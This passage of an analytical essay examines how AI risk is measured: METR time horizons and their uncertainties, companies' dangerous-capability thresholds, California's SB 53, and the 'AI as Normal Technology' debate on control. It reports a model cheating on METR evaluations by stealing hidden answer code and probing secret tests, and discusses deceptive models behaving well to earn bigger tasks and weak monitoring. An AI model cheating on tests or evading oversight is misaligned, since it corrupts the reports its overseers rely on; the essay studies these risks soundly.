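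METR has answered Kelly by showing exponential growth in the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. This measure helps in judging what an AI could do unaided. METR hasn't shown that intelligence itself grows exponentially, but the argument for danger doesn't require that.

### How reliable are the long horizons?

The exact horizons are much less certain than the trend. METR had human timings for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the others. It found that about 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length, so a task listed at 16 hours could actually take four. Tom Cunningham, a researcher at METR, has pointed out that consistent errors in the times listed for long tasks could also distort the measured recent acceleration, because only recent models can do those tasks.

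With so few long tasks, the estimate also depends on the statistical method. When METR altered Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were better than the real ones. This happened because failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve slope more gently, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. Leaving out the tasks that METR had published cut the estimate to about seven hours, mainly because Opus 4.6 had done very well on a handful of public research tasks.

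Cheating can make an estimate of a model's time horizon almost meaningless. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software. In one task, the model obtained hidden source code containing the expected answer, and in another it used its trial submissions to extract information about secret tests (METR, 2026). The Chinese outlet 新智元 reported in *OpenAI曝作弊门！GPT-5.6创史上最高作弊率* (2026) that the estimated horizon varied between 11.3 and 270 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 11,400 hours, the top of which is more than five years of full-time work.

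Counting these runs as failures makes sense for a customer, who gets nothing useful from a faked result. But a model that steals an answer from a system designed to hide it has also shown some skill at hacking, which is on Carlsmith's list of abilities that give power. A security officer would want to know about the theft, which a score that only records a failure leaves out. METR cautions that the wording of its prompts can affect how often models cheat, so the behavior isn't necessarily a fixed trait of the model.

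### Different domains and real work

Time horizons vary widely between kinds of work. In a note for METR on the original paper's limitations, one of its main authors says horizons for mathematics are fairly similar to those for software, but those for using a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter. The note puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

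METR found similar exponential growth in other domains, so the gap looks more like a delay. A time horizon that is 100 times shorter needs 6.6 doublings to catch up, which takes about four years if it doubles every seven months, or two years if it doubles every 3.6 months. This holds only if progress in the weaker domain continues at the same rate, which is far from certain for robots, since they need physical practice as well as computation.

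METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. They come with clear instructions, need little background knowledge and have answers that a computer can check. Developers can train models directly on such tasks by rewarding correct answers. This is much harder for work like choosing a research topic, where nobody may know for years whether the choice was good. AI is therefore likely to improve fastest on the tasks that are easiest to measure.

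Kwa and colleagues tested part of this objection by rating their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working. Models did worse on the messier tasks, but improved on them at a similar rate to the less messy ones. That is some reassurance about the trend, though even the messiest tasks were scored automatically.

Records from inside AI companies show a larger gap. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) examined how OpenAI's own researchers use agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that agents working without help completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models.

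The technology writer Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used this and similar data from Google to argue against forecasts based on METR's trend. He found that extrapolated horizons at 80% success were 33 times as long as OpenAI's real ones and 41 times as long as Google's for matching models. His figures imply that agents at OpenAI reach 80% success only on tasks of up to about 12 minutes.

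Naam compares real work with extrapolations from other test scores, so some of the gap may come from the extrapolation. The tasks may also explain some of it. A person had completed each of Kwa and colleagues' tasks at least once, which showed that it was possible, whereas employees sometimes ask for things that nobody could do with the information provided. If more than a fifth of requests were like that, even a perfect agent would have no 80% horizon. Still, agents that fail one short job in five need a lot of supervision, whatever the reason.

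Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested whether AI models could do the jobs of staff at Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI. They gave the models work such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standards they would apply to an employee. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of those standards on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if a person had submitted it.

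The mistakes suggest that GPT-6 Astra lacked the judgment to notice when an experiment had gone wrong. In a pilot experiment, it gave the models it was studying too little room to work, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported this as an important discovery about the models. No step was very long or difficult, but an experienced researcher would have seen that the setup was faulty. An agent that doesn't notice can spend the next 20 hours building on the mistake.

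Hong (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none of the six met Epoch's standard either. Part of this result comes from how Epoch chooses its tasks, because removing tasks once AI can do them leaves the ones it still fails. Epoch had removed a chart-making task, for example, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt, and Epoch's staff now leave some of that work to AI.

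Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who expects AI to remain under human control, welcomed METR's move to more creative tests in November. He wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks and said a fuller understanding would take much more work. METR's Matt Putz likewise expects trends on tasks without checkable answers to remain hard to establish. Kapoor and the people most worried about AI would most like to see a trend on those tasks, but so far METR has little more than the improvement from "clearly below" to "borderline above".

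### Still a single scale

The time horizon ranks every model on a single scale, as the old charts of intelligence did, but this scale is based on named tasks and uses a unit anyone can understand. People who dislike the choice of tasks can pick others and recalculate.

The measured length depends on the choice of tasks. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, GPT-5's horizon rose from 2.3 hours to 3.6 and the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by more than half, although neither model had changed. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would predict this for any score that combines many tasks.

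A single horizon also doesn't show how uneven a model's results are. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, which is close to GPT-5's horizon, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If human time determined how hard a task was for an AI, GPT-5 should have succeeded about half the time on each of them. A finding from OpenAI supports the critics even more: the price paid for a freelance programming job, which ought to be a rough guide to the hours involved, didn't correlate with a model's success rate.

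Two models with identical horizons could therefore be good at different things. A model with a longer horizon isn't necessarily better at every task, and METR doesn't claim that it is. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, which in effect describes a model's capabilities with a separate horizon for each kind of task.

The scale also doesn't mark a human level. Task length is measured by how long people take, but people don't complete every task they attempt. In the original study, they succeeded in only 286 of 558 timed attempts at tasks from the largest suite, often failing for reasons that had little to do with difficulty. Anyone claiming that AI has overtaken humans would need to specify which humans, at what work and with how much preparation. The horizon avoids the vague phrase "smarter than humans", but it can't provide a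 date when AI overtakes them.

### From long tasks to disempowerment

The ability to complete longer tasks makes AI more useful and, for the same reason, could make it more dangerous. Kwa and colleagues mention systems that could develop weapons or copy themselves and adapt outside human control, both of which take many steps. But an AI could do a month of programming without threatening anyone, so an argument about disempowerment needs several more premises.

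For task length to support an argument for AI risk, AI must be able to complete long tasks that bring power. METR's tests cover cybersecurity and AI research, but not persuasion, running an organization or winning a war. The test tasks are also self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months require collaboration. In its note, METR points out that a three-year horizon could mean doing a three-year project with regular advice from a manager, or doing the whole job alone. Only an AI that could work without the advice would pose much of a threat to the manager.

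An AI carrying out a harmful plan also has to be reliable at steps where failure could end the plan. An agent that fails one of METR's tasks scores zero, but an AI caught stealing money or copying itself to another server might not be able to try again. If a plan had five such steps and the AI had a 50% chance of getting through each, it would succeed about 3% of the time. At 99% for each, it would succeed about 95% of the time. METR can't yet measure 99% horizons, because that would take around 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths and almost no scoring errors. An AI would need less reliability if it could try repeatedly without anyone noticing, or if a single success did irreversible harm.

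In the remaining steps, as in Carlsmith's argument, an AI pursues something people didn't intend and people fail to stop it. METR's cheating results are relevant to the first of these, since GPT-5.6 Sol broke the rules of its tests to get a better score. They don't show that it would break rules to gain power over people. The time horizon also doesn't measure how well defenders would respond, and they would have AI with long horizons too.

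Some people expect AI to close these gaps by speeding up AI research. METR looked for signs of this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from what remained that AI had probably already doubled the pace of Anthropic's progress. If such gains compound, she argues, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra is used to measuring AI in hours of human work, but she still uses the word "superintelligence" to describe where the trend leads. Nobody has worked out how long a task an AI would have to complete before people could no longer control it.

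## Specific dangerous capabilities

A long task can be harmless, so some researchers and companies focus on particular abilities that could cause great harm instead of general measures of ability. Developers test a model for each of these abilities and add safeguards once it reaches a stated level, called the dangerous capability threshold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with such policies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the chipmaker NVIDIA.

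### The list from 2023

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), by Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind and others, was the first full statement of the approach. It lists nine dangerous abilities a model might have: hacking, deception, persuasion, political strategy, acquiring weapons, long-term planning, AI development, awareness of its own situation, and spreading copies of itself outside its developer's control. Two of the co-authors had disagreed about how a takeover might go but could still agree on what to test for. Paul Christiano had doubted that one team could outgrow the rest of the world, and Daniel Kokotajlo had compared an AI takeover to the Spanish conquests.

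Shevlane and colleagues separated what a model could do from what it would be inclined to do. They proposed that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it has harmful goals. Extreme harm might mean tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Assuming misuse or harmful goals means testers don't have to find out what a model is inclined to do, which is much harder than finding out what it can do.

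The scalar critique doesn't touch this rule, because nobody has to combine the abilities into one score.

To assess weapons risk, testers often measure *uplift*, the difference an AI makes to what people can do. In 2025 Anthropic gave two groups the same written planning exercise about biological weapons. One group had Claude Opus 4 and the other had only the internet. The group with the AI averaged 63% and the other 25%, an uplift of about 2.5 times. A written exercise can't show whether anyone would succeed in a laboratory. But it compares people who have the AI with people who don't, so the result doesn't depend on whether "smarter than a biologist" has any meaning.

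### Thresholds at three companies

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. The higher one concerns new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only a few hundred.

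OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three areas (biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets a "High" and a "Critical" capability level in each. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also identifies levels of ability at which a model could cause severe harm. The table gives Google DeepMind's thresholds from the 2025 version.

| | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattack | Automated AI research |
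|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help to people with basic technical training | No separate threshold | AI could replace the whole research staff, or progress doubles and AI is a plausible cause |
| OpenAI | High: enough help for a novice to make a known threat | High: removes the obstacles to attacks on a large scale | High: as useful as a good mid-career engineer assisting every researcher |
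| Google DeepMind | Enough help to people with low or medium resources to add severe harm | Enough help with major attacks to add severe harm | AI makes progress substantially faster than in the past |

It is easier to show that a model has an ability than to show that it lacks one, so companies often act when they can no longer rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against weapons misuse, including programs called classifiers that block dangerous exchanges. Two months later, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having High capability for biological and chemical weapons. In August 2025, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the company's early warning threshold for such weapons.

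Models can approach a threshold quickly. Capture-the-flag exercises test hacking skill by having contestants find text hidden in a practice system. GPT-5 scored 27% on one in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), OpenAI had begun planning as though each new model could reach the High level of cybersecurity risk. By 2026 it had rated GPT-5.6 Sol and other models High. OpenAI then announced that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for a newer model, a conclusion it had reached only the night before.

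Safeguards can fail even when a developer recognizes that a model has reached a threshold. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, notes that Anthropic disclosed a gap in its weapons classifiers that went unnoticed for eleven months.

### A list in law

California has written a list of this kind into law. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of these things:

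- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

A court could apply this definition without deciding what intelligence is. But $1 billion is a thousandth of the damage in Carlsmith's fourth premise, and even that damage falls far short of disempowerment. "Single incident" also excludes the slow accumulation of damage that worries Kasirzadeh. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for much larger harms, such as threats to human existence, and deals with the legal definition in separate documents.

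### Measuring automated AI research

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research has the most detailed public measurements. A company can cross it without a model that replaces its researchers if the rate of AI progress doubles. The new rate must be twice what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice the fastest rate it saw over at least three generations of models before AI gave such help. Automation must plausibly be a substantial cause, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

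Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. At twice the rate, the yearly gain would be 81-fold (9²). Doubling every researcher's productivity might not achieve this, since twice the work doesn't always produce twice the progress.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised it. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that the team was not unanimous.

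The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how difficulty varies between tasks, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. The estimate is 1.4 when models from all developers are included.

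Anthropic's threshold relies on a single scale, even though the focus on specific capabilities was supposed to make one unnecessary. The threshold refers to progress in "aggregate capabilities", and whether the pace of that progress has nearly tripled or barely increased depends on the assumptions behind the aggregate.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the rate of progress rose from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the rate without AI would have been 1.2. AI would then have multiplied progress by 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7, which is less than a doubling. But the shortfall is much smaller than the uncertainty, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the view of METR's Ajeya Cotra that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

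Researchers' own estimates are much higher. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. But as Brinsa points out, an experiment that now takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run, so Kelly's objection to thinkism evidently applies inside AI companies too.

Outsiders can't check METR's conclusion properly. Anthropic defended its redactions by saying the missing evidence could help other developers speed up. METR also worked from records and interviews and didn't try the unreleased models itself. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its scaling policy, agreed with many of the findings but acknowledged the redactions made them harder to verify.

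Anthropic's public position changed quickly. In an August report, it said AI was speeding up its research, but by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version of that report put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

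In early November, Anthropic told prospective shareholders in a filing that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. *Anthropic* (Ghosts in the Machine, 2026) reports that the filing also admitted the company had previously failed to notice such an acceleration until after it had happened. On November 10, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that judgment uncertain.

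### When safety depends on inability

A model below a capability threshold seems safe because it can't do the harm, whatever its goals or those of its users. Much of the reassurance about current AI takes this form. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight claims about the risk that a misaligned model could do serious damage. The first is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Others are that harmful goals are unlikely to have gone unnoticed and that Anthropic would probably catch a harmful act in time.

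Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment. They also doubted that the report's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but asked for no redactions.

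Limited ability is only temporary reassurance. The risk can be treated as the product of three probabilities: that a model is able to cause a catastrophe, that it tries, and that nobody stops it. If the chance that it is able is 1%, the risk can't exceed 1%, even if the other two probabilities are unknown. If that chance rises to 90%, the risk stays within 1% only if the chance that the model tries and nobody stops it is no more than about 1.1%. Showing that the risk is still low then depends almost entirely on evidence about the model's goals and about monitoring, and METR found that evidence weak.

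Anthropic anticipated this change. Its policy allows the case for safety to rest heavily on limited capabilities at first, but the company expects later versions to add restrictions on what AI can access, monitoring, and evidence that models aren't inclined to deceive. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* raised its assessment of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". According to the report, the company's best task-based tests of AI research had also stopped being useful, because models now did too well for the tests to show the limits of their abilities.

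In May, METR (2026) had found a similar problem when it reviewed Anthropic's earlier claim that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used models, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, because later evidence suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research in any key field. Part of that evidence was that nobody had publicly reported it doing so. A lack of reports can reassure people only until the first one appears, which may be too late to prevent the harm.

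### Thresholds that move

Companies write their own thresholds, run most of the tests and interpret the results, so they could redraw a threshold when a model gets close to it. Anthropic's published record of changes gives some support to the suspicion that this happens. Its first policy, from 2023, required stronger safeguards for a model that could copy itself and adapt without human help. In October 2024, Anthropic turned this threshold into a "checkpoint" that only calls for more tests and faster preparation.

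On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer covered any sophisticated insiders, eight days before it first applied the standard to a model. In 2026 it revised its threshold for new biological weapons once and its threshold for automated AI research twice. Since the second of these AI research revisions, in July, a doubling of the rate of progress caused by AI no longer counts if it only offsets a slowdown from other causes. For example, if progress without AI fell to half its old rate and AI restored it, the threshold would not be crossed.

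Anthropic says it made these changes because it had learned more about the risks. It decided that the ability to self-replicate, at the level it first described, didn't need the stronger safeguards. For the July revision, its explanation was that the threshold is meant to detect runaway self-improvement, and that steady progress gives little reason to expect acceleration. This distinction is reasonable, but it also makes the threshold harder to cross.

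Some of the changes made the rules stricter. Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in 2024 and one for more advanced weapons programs in 2025. Google DeepMind (2025) sharpened its definitions to focus on the most critical threats, then added a set of "tracked" levels in April 2026. Anthropic's November announcement also counts against the suspicion, since a company determined to stay below its threshold would be unlikely to declare it met because of future models. But Anthropic made the announcement in a prospectus, and rapid progress appeals to investors.

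What happens when a model crosses a threshold may matter more than where the threshold lies. Anthropic's earlier policies committed it to adequate safeguards whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 it replaced that commitment with plans for itself and recommendations for the whole industry, which it said it couldn't promise to follow alone. It reasoned that if careful developers pause, the least careful will set the pace. It still promises to delay development in some circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead. When a model crosses the threshold for AI research, Anthropic may also have to get an outside review of its risk report if the public version leaves out too much for readers to judge.

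*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the framework's 2026 version, finds that Google's policy also depends on internal judgment, with limited outside accountability.

### Combinations and omissions

The nine abilities on Shevlane and colleagues' list form 502 combinations of two or more (2⁹ − 9 − 1), and no company tests them all. A model might fall below the thresholds for both persuasion and hacking, yet still be dangerous because it could use each to make up for the limits of the other. Shevlane and colleagues were aware of this problem and wanted developers to judge a model's whole profile of abilities. They also noted that people or other AI systems might supply an ability the model lacked.

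Defenders of the approach can also start from a way things might go wrong and work out which abilities it would require. Anthropic does this in its threshold for misaligned AI, which describes systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a "moderate capacity" for acting on their own and for subterfuge. Such systems could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects the risk to arise first inside AI companies, where a model might influence how developers train its successors.

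None of those abilities has to be superhuman, and trust and access aren't abilities. People could therefore push a model over this threshold by giving it more responsibility, without changing the model itself. Testing the model on its own wouldn't detect that, so somebody also has to keep track of how companies use it.

A list can also leave out a well-known danger. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that cyberattack isn't among the core threats in Anthropic's August report, though OpenAI and Google DeepMind both have thresholds for it. OpenAI's first framework, in 2023, covered persuasion, but the 2025 version dropped it as a tracked category. Anthropic's threshold for AI research partly protects against omissions, because faster AI progress could bring on threats nobody has listed. But it gives warning of them only if faster research causes them.

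### Misuse and loss of control

The thresholds for weapons and cyberattack mostly concern people using AI to hurt others. A terrorist who caused a pandemic with an AI's help might kill millions, but the survivors would still control their future. COVID-19, which Anthropic uses as a benchmark for the harm from new weapons, did not take control of government away from people. Critch and Krueger's "minimum viable existential risks" were sets of abilities that might make an AI unstoppable, a far higher standard than most company thresholds.

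The safeguards differ as well. Classifiers make it harder for a user to get dangerous help, and security keeps thieves from copying the model. Neither is designed to stop a model that pursues its own goals inside the company that built it. To stop such a model, developers need the monitoring and evidence about goals that METR found inadequate.

Tests for misuse also provide some information about disempowerment, because an AI seeking power could use many of the same abilities as a criminal. If a model can't help a person break into a well-defended network, it probably can't break into one on its own. The ability to help a person do harm is weaker evidence that a model would do harm on its own, because an AI that gives excellent advice about a weapon might have no way to build one and no reason to want to.

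Automated AI research is the capability most closely connected to loss of control, since AI abilities could grow faster than people learn to test and restrain them. But Carlsmith's premises about power-seeking would still have to hold, because a company's models could cross its threshold for automated research and still do exactly what their developers ask.

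## AI as Normal Technology: critics replace the word and reach the opposite conclusion

Nearly all of these arguments depend on people losing control of AI at some point. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, argues that people can keep control. Like Kevin Kelly, Narayanan and Kapoor deny that anyone can rank minds on a single scale, and they call superintelligence, as usually conceived, incoherent. Much like the people they criticize, they then restate the danger without that word, as AI becoming more capable, gaining power from its capabilities, and escaping people's control.

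*AI as Normal Technology* counts even electricity and the internet as normal technologies. It predicts that AI will change the world as much as they did, over decades, while remaining a tool. The phrase "normal technology" combines a description of today's AI, a prediction and advice on how to treat it, so no single fact could refute it. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) calls this worldview almost tautological and explains that it was stated because the superintelligence worldview contradicts it.

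### Power from tools

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably grow indefinitely, and they don't care whether anyone calls the result superhuman. People could still prevent disaster by stopping capable systems from gaining power, or by making sure that powerful systems have goals that match people's, which researchers call alignment. Those who fear superintelligence mostly have little hope of limiting AI's power and work on alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor have little hope for alignment and would work on limiting AI's power instead.

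Narayanan and Kapoor cite human history as evidence that power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, doesn't follow from intelligence. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the climate because they have better knowledge, tools and organizations. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool, and conclude that there is no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with AI.

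This affects every argument that defines the danger in terms of power. On tasks that bring power, Carlsmith compares an AI with the best humans, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor would compare it with the best humans using similar AI. Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of AI copies would also count toward human power as long as people controlled them.

*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that the comparison is true by definition, because it credits people with every improvement in AI. After losing to the computer Deep Blue in 1997, the chess champion Garry Kasparov argued that a human and a computer together would beat any computer alone. By about 2013, the human no longer helped the team. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the machines' lead in chess to speed, which they think matters in few real jobs.

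More fundamentally, the comparison assumes that people control the AI, which is what the argument was supposed to show. People with AI can at least match AI alone by following its recommendations, but only if the AI honestly gives them its best advice and doesn't act without them.

The best-known reply is the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which the blogger Scott Alexander wrote with colleagues in 2025. It defends the word "superintelligence" with a joke from a 2017 paper by Ben Garfinkel and others, who used the usual objections to superintelligence to "prove" that no machine could be larger than a human. Whether a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person depends on how you measure, but a jumbo jet is larger by any measure. Similarly, Alexander and his co-authors think the question of whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein has no answer,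 but they have no doubt that he was smarter than a tree shrew.

This repeats Felten's point about center fielders, which holds for a machine that beats people at everything, but the AI of late 2026 is more like the snake.

### Slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between the invention of AI methods, the development of products, and *diffusion*, society's adoption of those products. Rapid invention needn't mean rapid diffusion. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Electricity took about 40 years to make factories much more productive.

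Safety concerns slow diffusion further, and hospitals have good reason to be careful. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the clues it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which could not help warn that doctor.

This part of the case is most relevant to transformative AI. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, even a model that could do every job would take decades to produce Cotra's tenfold increase in growth. Their argument also helps explain why METR's time horizons are so much longer than the tasks companies can safely hand over.

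Alexander and his co-authors answer that hospitals and courts are the most cautious adopters, and that the boldest adopters determine how fast AI spreads. Doctors didn't wait for their hospitals to adopt AI, and in one study 76% of them used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. The adopters that matter most in the AI Futures Project's scenario are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies can use a new model the day it is ready, so slow diffusion elsewhere would do little to delay automated AI research.

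Narayanan and Kapoor left military AI out of their essay because it involves classified capabilities and needs its own analysis. That is a reasonable limit for an essay on economic change, but it excludes one of the most likely routes to a decisive strategic advantage.

Slow diffusion doesn't protect against criminals either, because an attacker can do harm without waiting for organizations to adopt AI, as Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) point out in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more.

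*AI is not normal technology* grants that *AI as Normal Technology* may be right about how slowly AI will spread, but denies that this matters, because a slow change can still be unlike any before it. Speed does affect the danger, since people would have more time to notice and correct mistakes if the change took 50 years. But a slow transition could still end with AI in charge, for example if nations gradually gave up control in the way Critch and Krueger describe.

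### Tasks with a ceiling

Some tasks involve so much chance that nobody can do them very well. Narayanan and Kapoor think people are already near the limit of what's possible in several of these. They predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests.

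Forecasting shows how such a limit works. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If an event has a true chance p and the forecaster says q, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

and no amount of skill reduces the first term. For an event with a 70% chance, a perfect forecaster would average 0.21, while someone who said 60% would average 0.22. If human experts are that close, a superhuman forecaster has almost nothing to gain.

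However, the limit depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose better information would show that half of these 70% events have a 90% chance and the other half a 50% chance. The best possible average then falls to 0.17. So an AI could do better than a "perfect" human forecaster by reading far more than any person, even if many events depend on chance.

Persuasion matters more to the argument for danger. Carlsmith lists it among the abilities that bring power, and it is most of what Critch and Krueger mean by social acumen. If people are already close to the limit of how persuasive anyone can be, an AI would have to gain power in some other way, such as hacking.

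Alexander and his co-authors agree that limits exist but see no reason to put them at the human level. Evolution did not select our ancestors for accurate forecasting. A writer in 1980 might have thought professional pundits were the best possible forecasters, but the psychologist Philip Tetlock then identified ordinary people who did better, and later teams with software did better still.

*AI is not normal technology* goes further, calling both predictions, about forecasting and persuasion, "baseless claims" that are already proving false. It cites the Forecasting Research Institute, which found that AI models had overtaken the median member of the public at forecasting but trailed the best human forecasters by about 20%. The institute expected the models to close that gap by mid-2027. The paper also cites an experiment in which GPT-4, when given personal details about its opponents, was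 usually more persuasive than a human debater.

Neither result refutes what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. The models were still behind trained forecasters, and people lose nothing by changing their minds in a debate. Narayanan and Kapoor had already criticized persuasion tests for their low stakes, including one in which the people being persuaded risked only a £20 bonus that would go to charity. The essay has a stronger example in protein structures, where people had reached about 40% accuracy and Google DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%. Speed doesn't explain that gap or this year's mathematical proofs.

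### Control without alignment

Narayanan and Kapoor think the debate about control has concentrated on two extremes, trusting a model to behave well and having a person approve everything it does. Engineers have many methods in between, such as auditing a system before its release, monitoring it, limiting its access to what it needs, making its actions reversible, and installing circuit breakers that stop it when something goes wrong. Simpler and more reliable AI can also monitor more capable AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of controlling machines as those machines take over other tasks.

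"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that companies will want control over AI because unreliable AI is bad for business. In self-driving cars, Waymo was cautious and came to lead the field, while Cruise was more aggressive, lost its license and closed. The same pressure should lead companies to reject an AI that takes its instructions too literally. If a robot stole paperclips because someone asked for them quickly, its owner would stop using it long before putting it in charge of a factory.

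This part of the essay challenges Carlsmith's premises that people will deploy power-seeking systems and fail to correct them. It also conflicts with safeguards based on dangerous capability thresholds, because Narayanan and Kapoor want the main defenses outside the model. An attacker may ask a model only for a persuasive email, and the request doesn't show whether the email is for marketing or fraud. Email filters and secure browsers can stop the fraud no matter who wrote the message. For biological weapons, the equivalent is screening orders for the materials.

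The AI Futures Project welcomes such controls as a way to gain time while AI is near the human level. For AI beyond that level, Alexander and his co-authors compare the problem to espionage. A good password will keep out an ordinary criminal but not the Mossad, and intelligence agencies with excellent computer security still have to worry about their own staff's loyalty.

If an AI behaves well in minor jobs because it expects to be given a more important one, passing tests in those jobs shows little about how it will behave in the important one. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem and note that defenders have an advantage, since they can examine a model's internals and use other AI to catch deception.

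The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 provides some support for each side. OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for the tests, so ordinary precautions of the kind Narayanan and Kapoor recommend might have caught the agents early. But a leading company had chosen not to take those precautions, despite its commercial interest in avoiding embarrassment.

### The common ground

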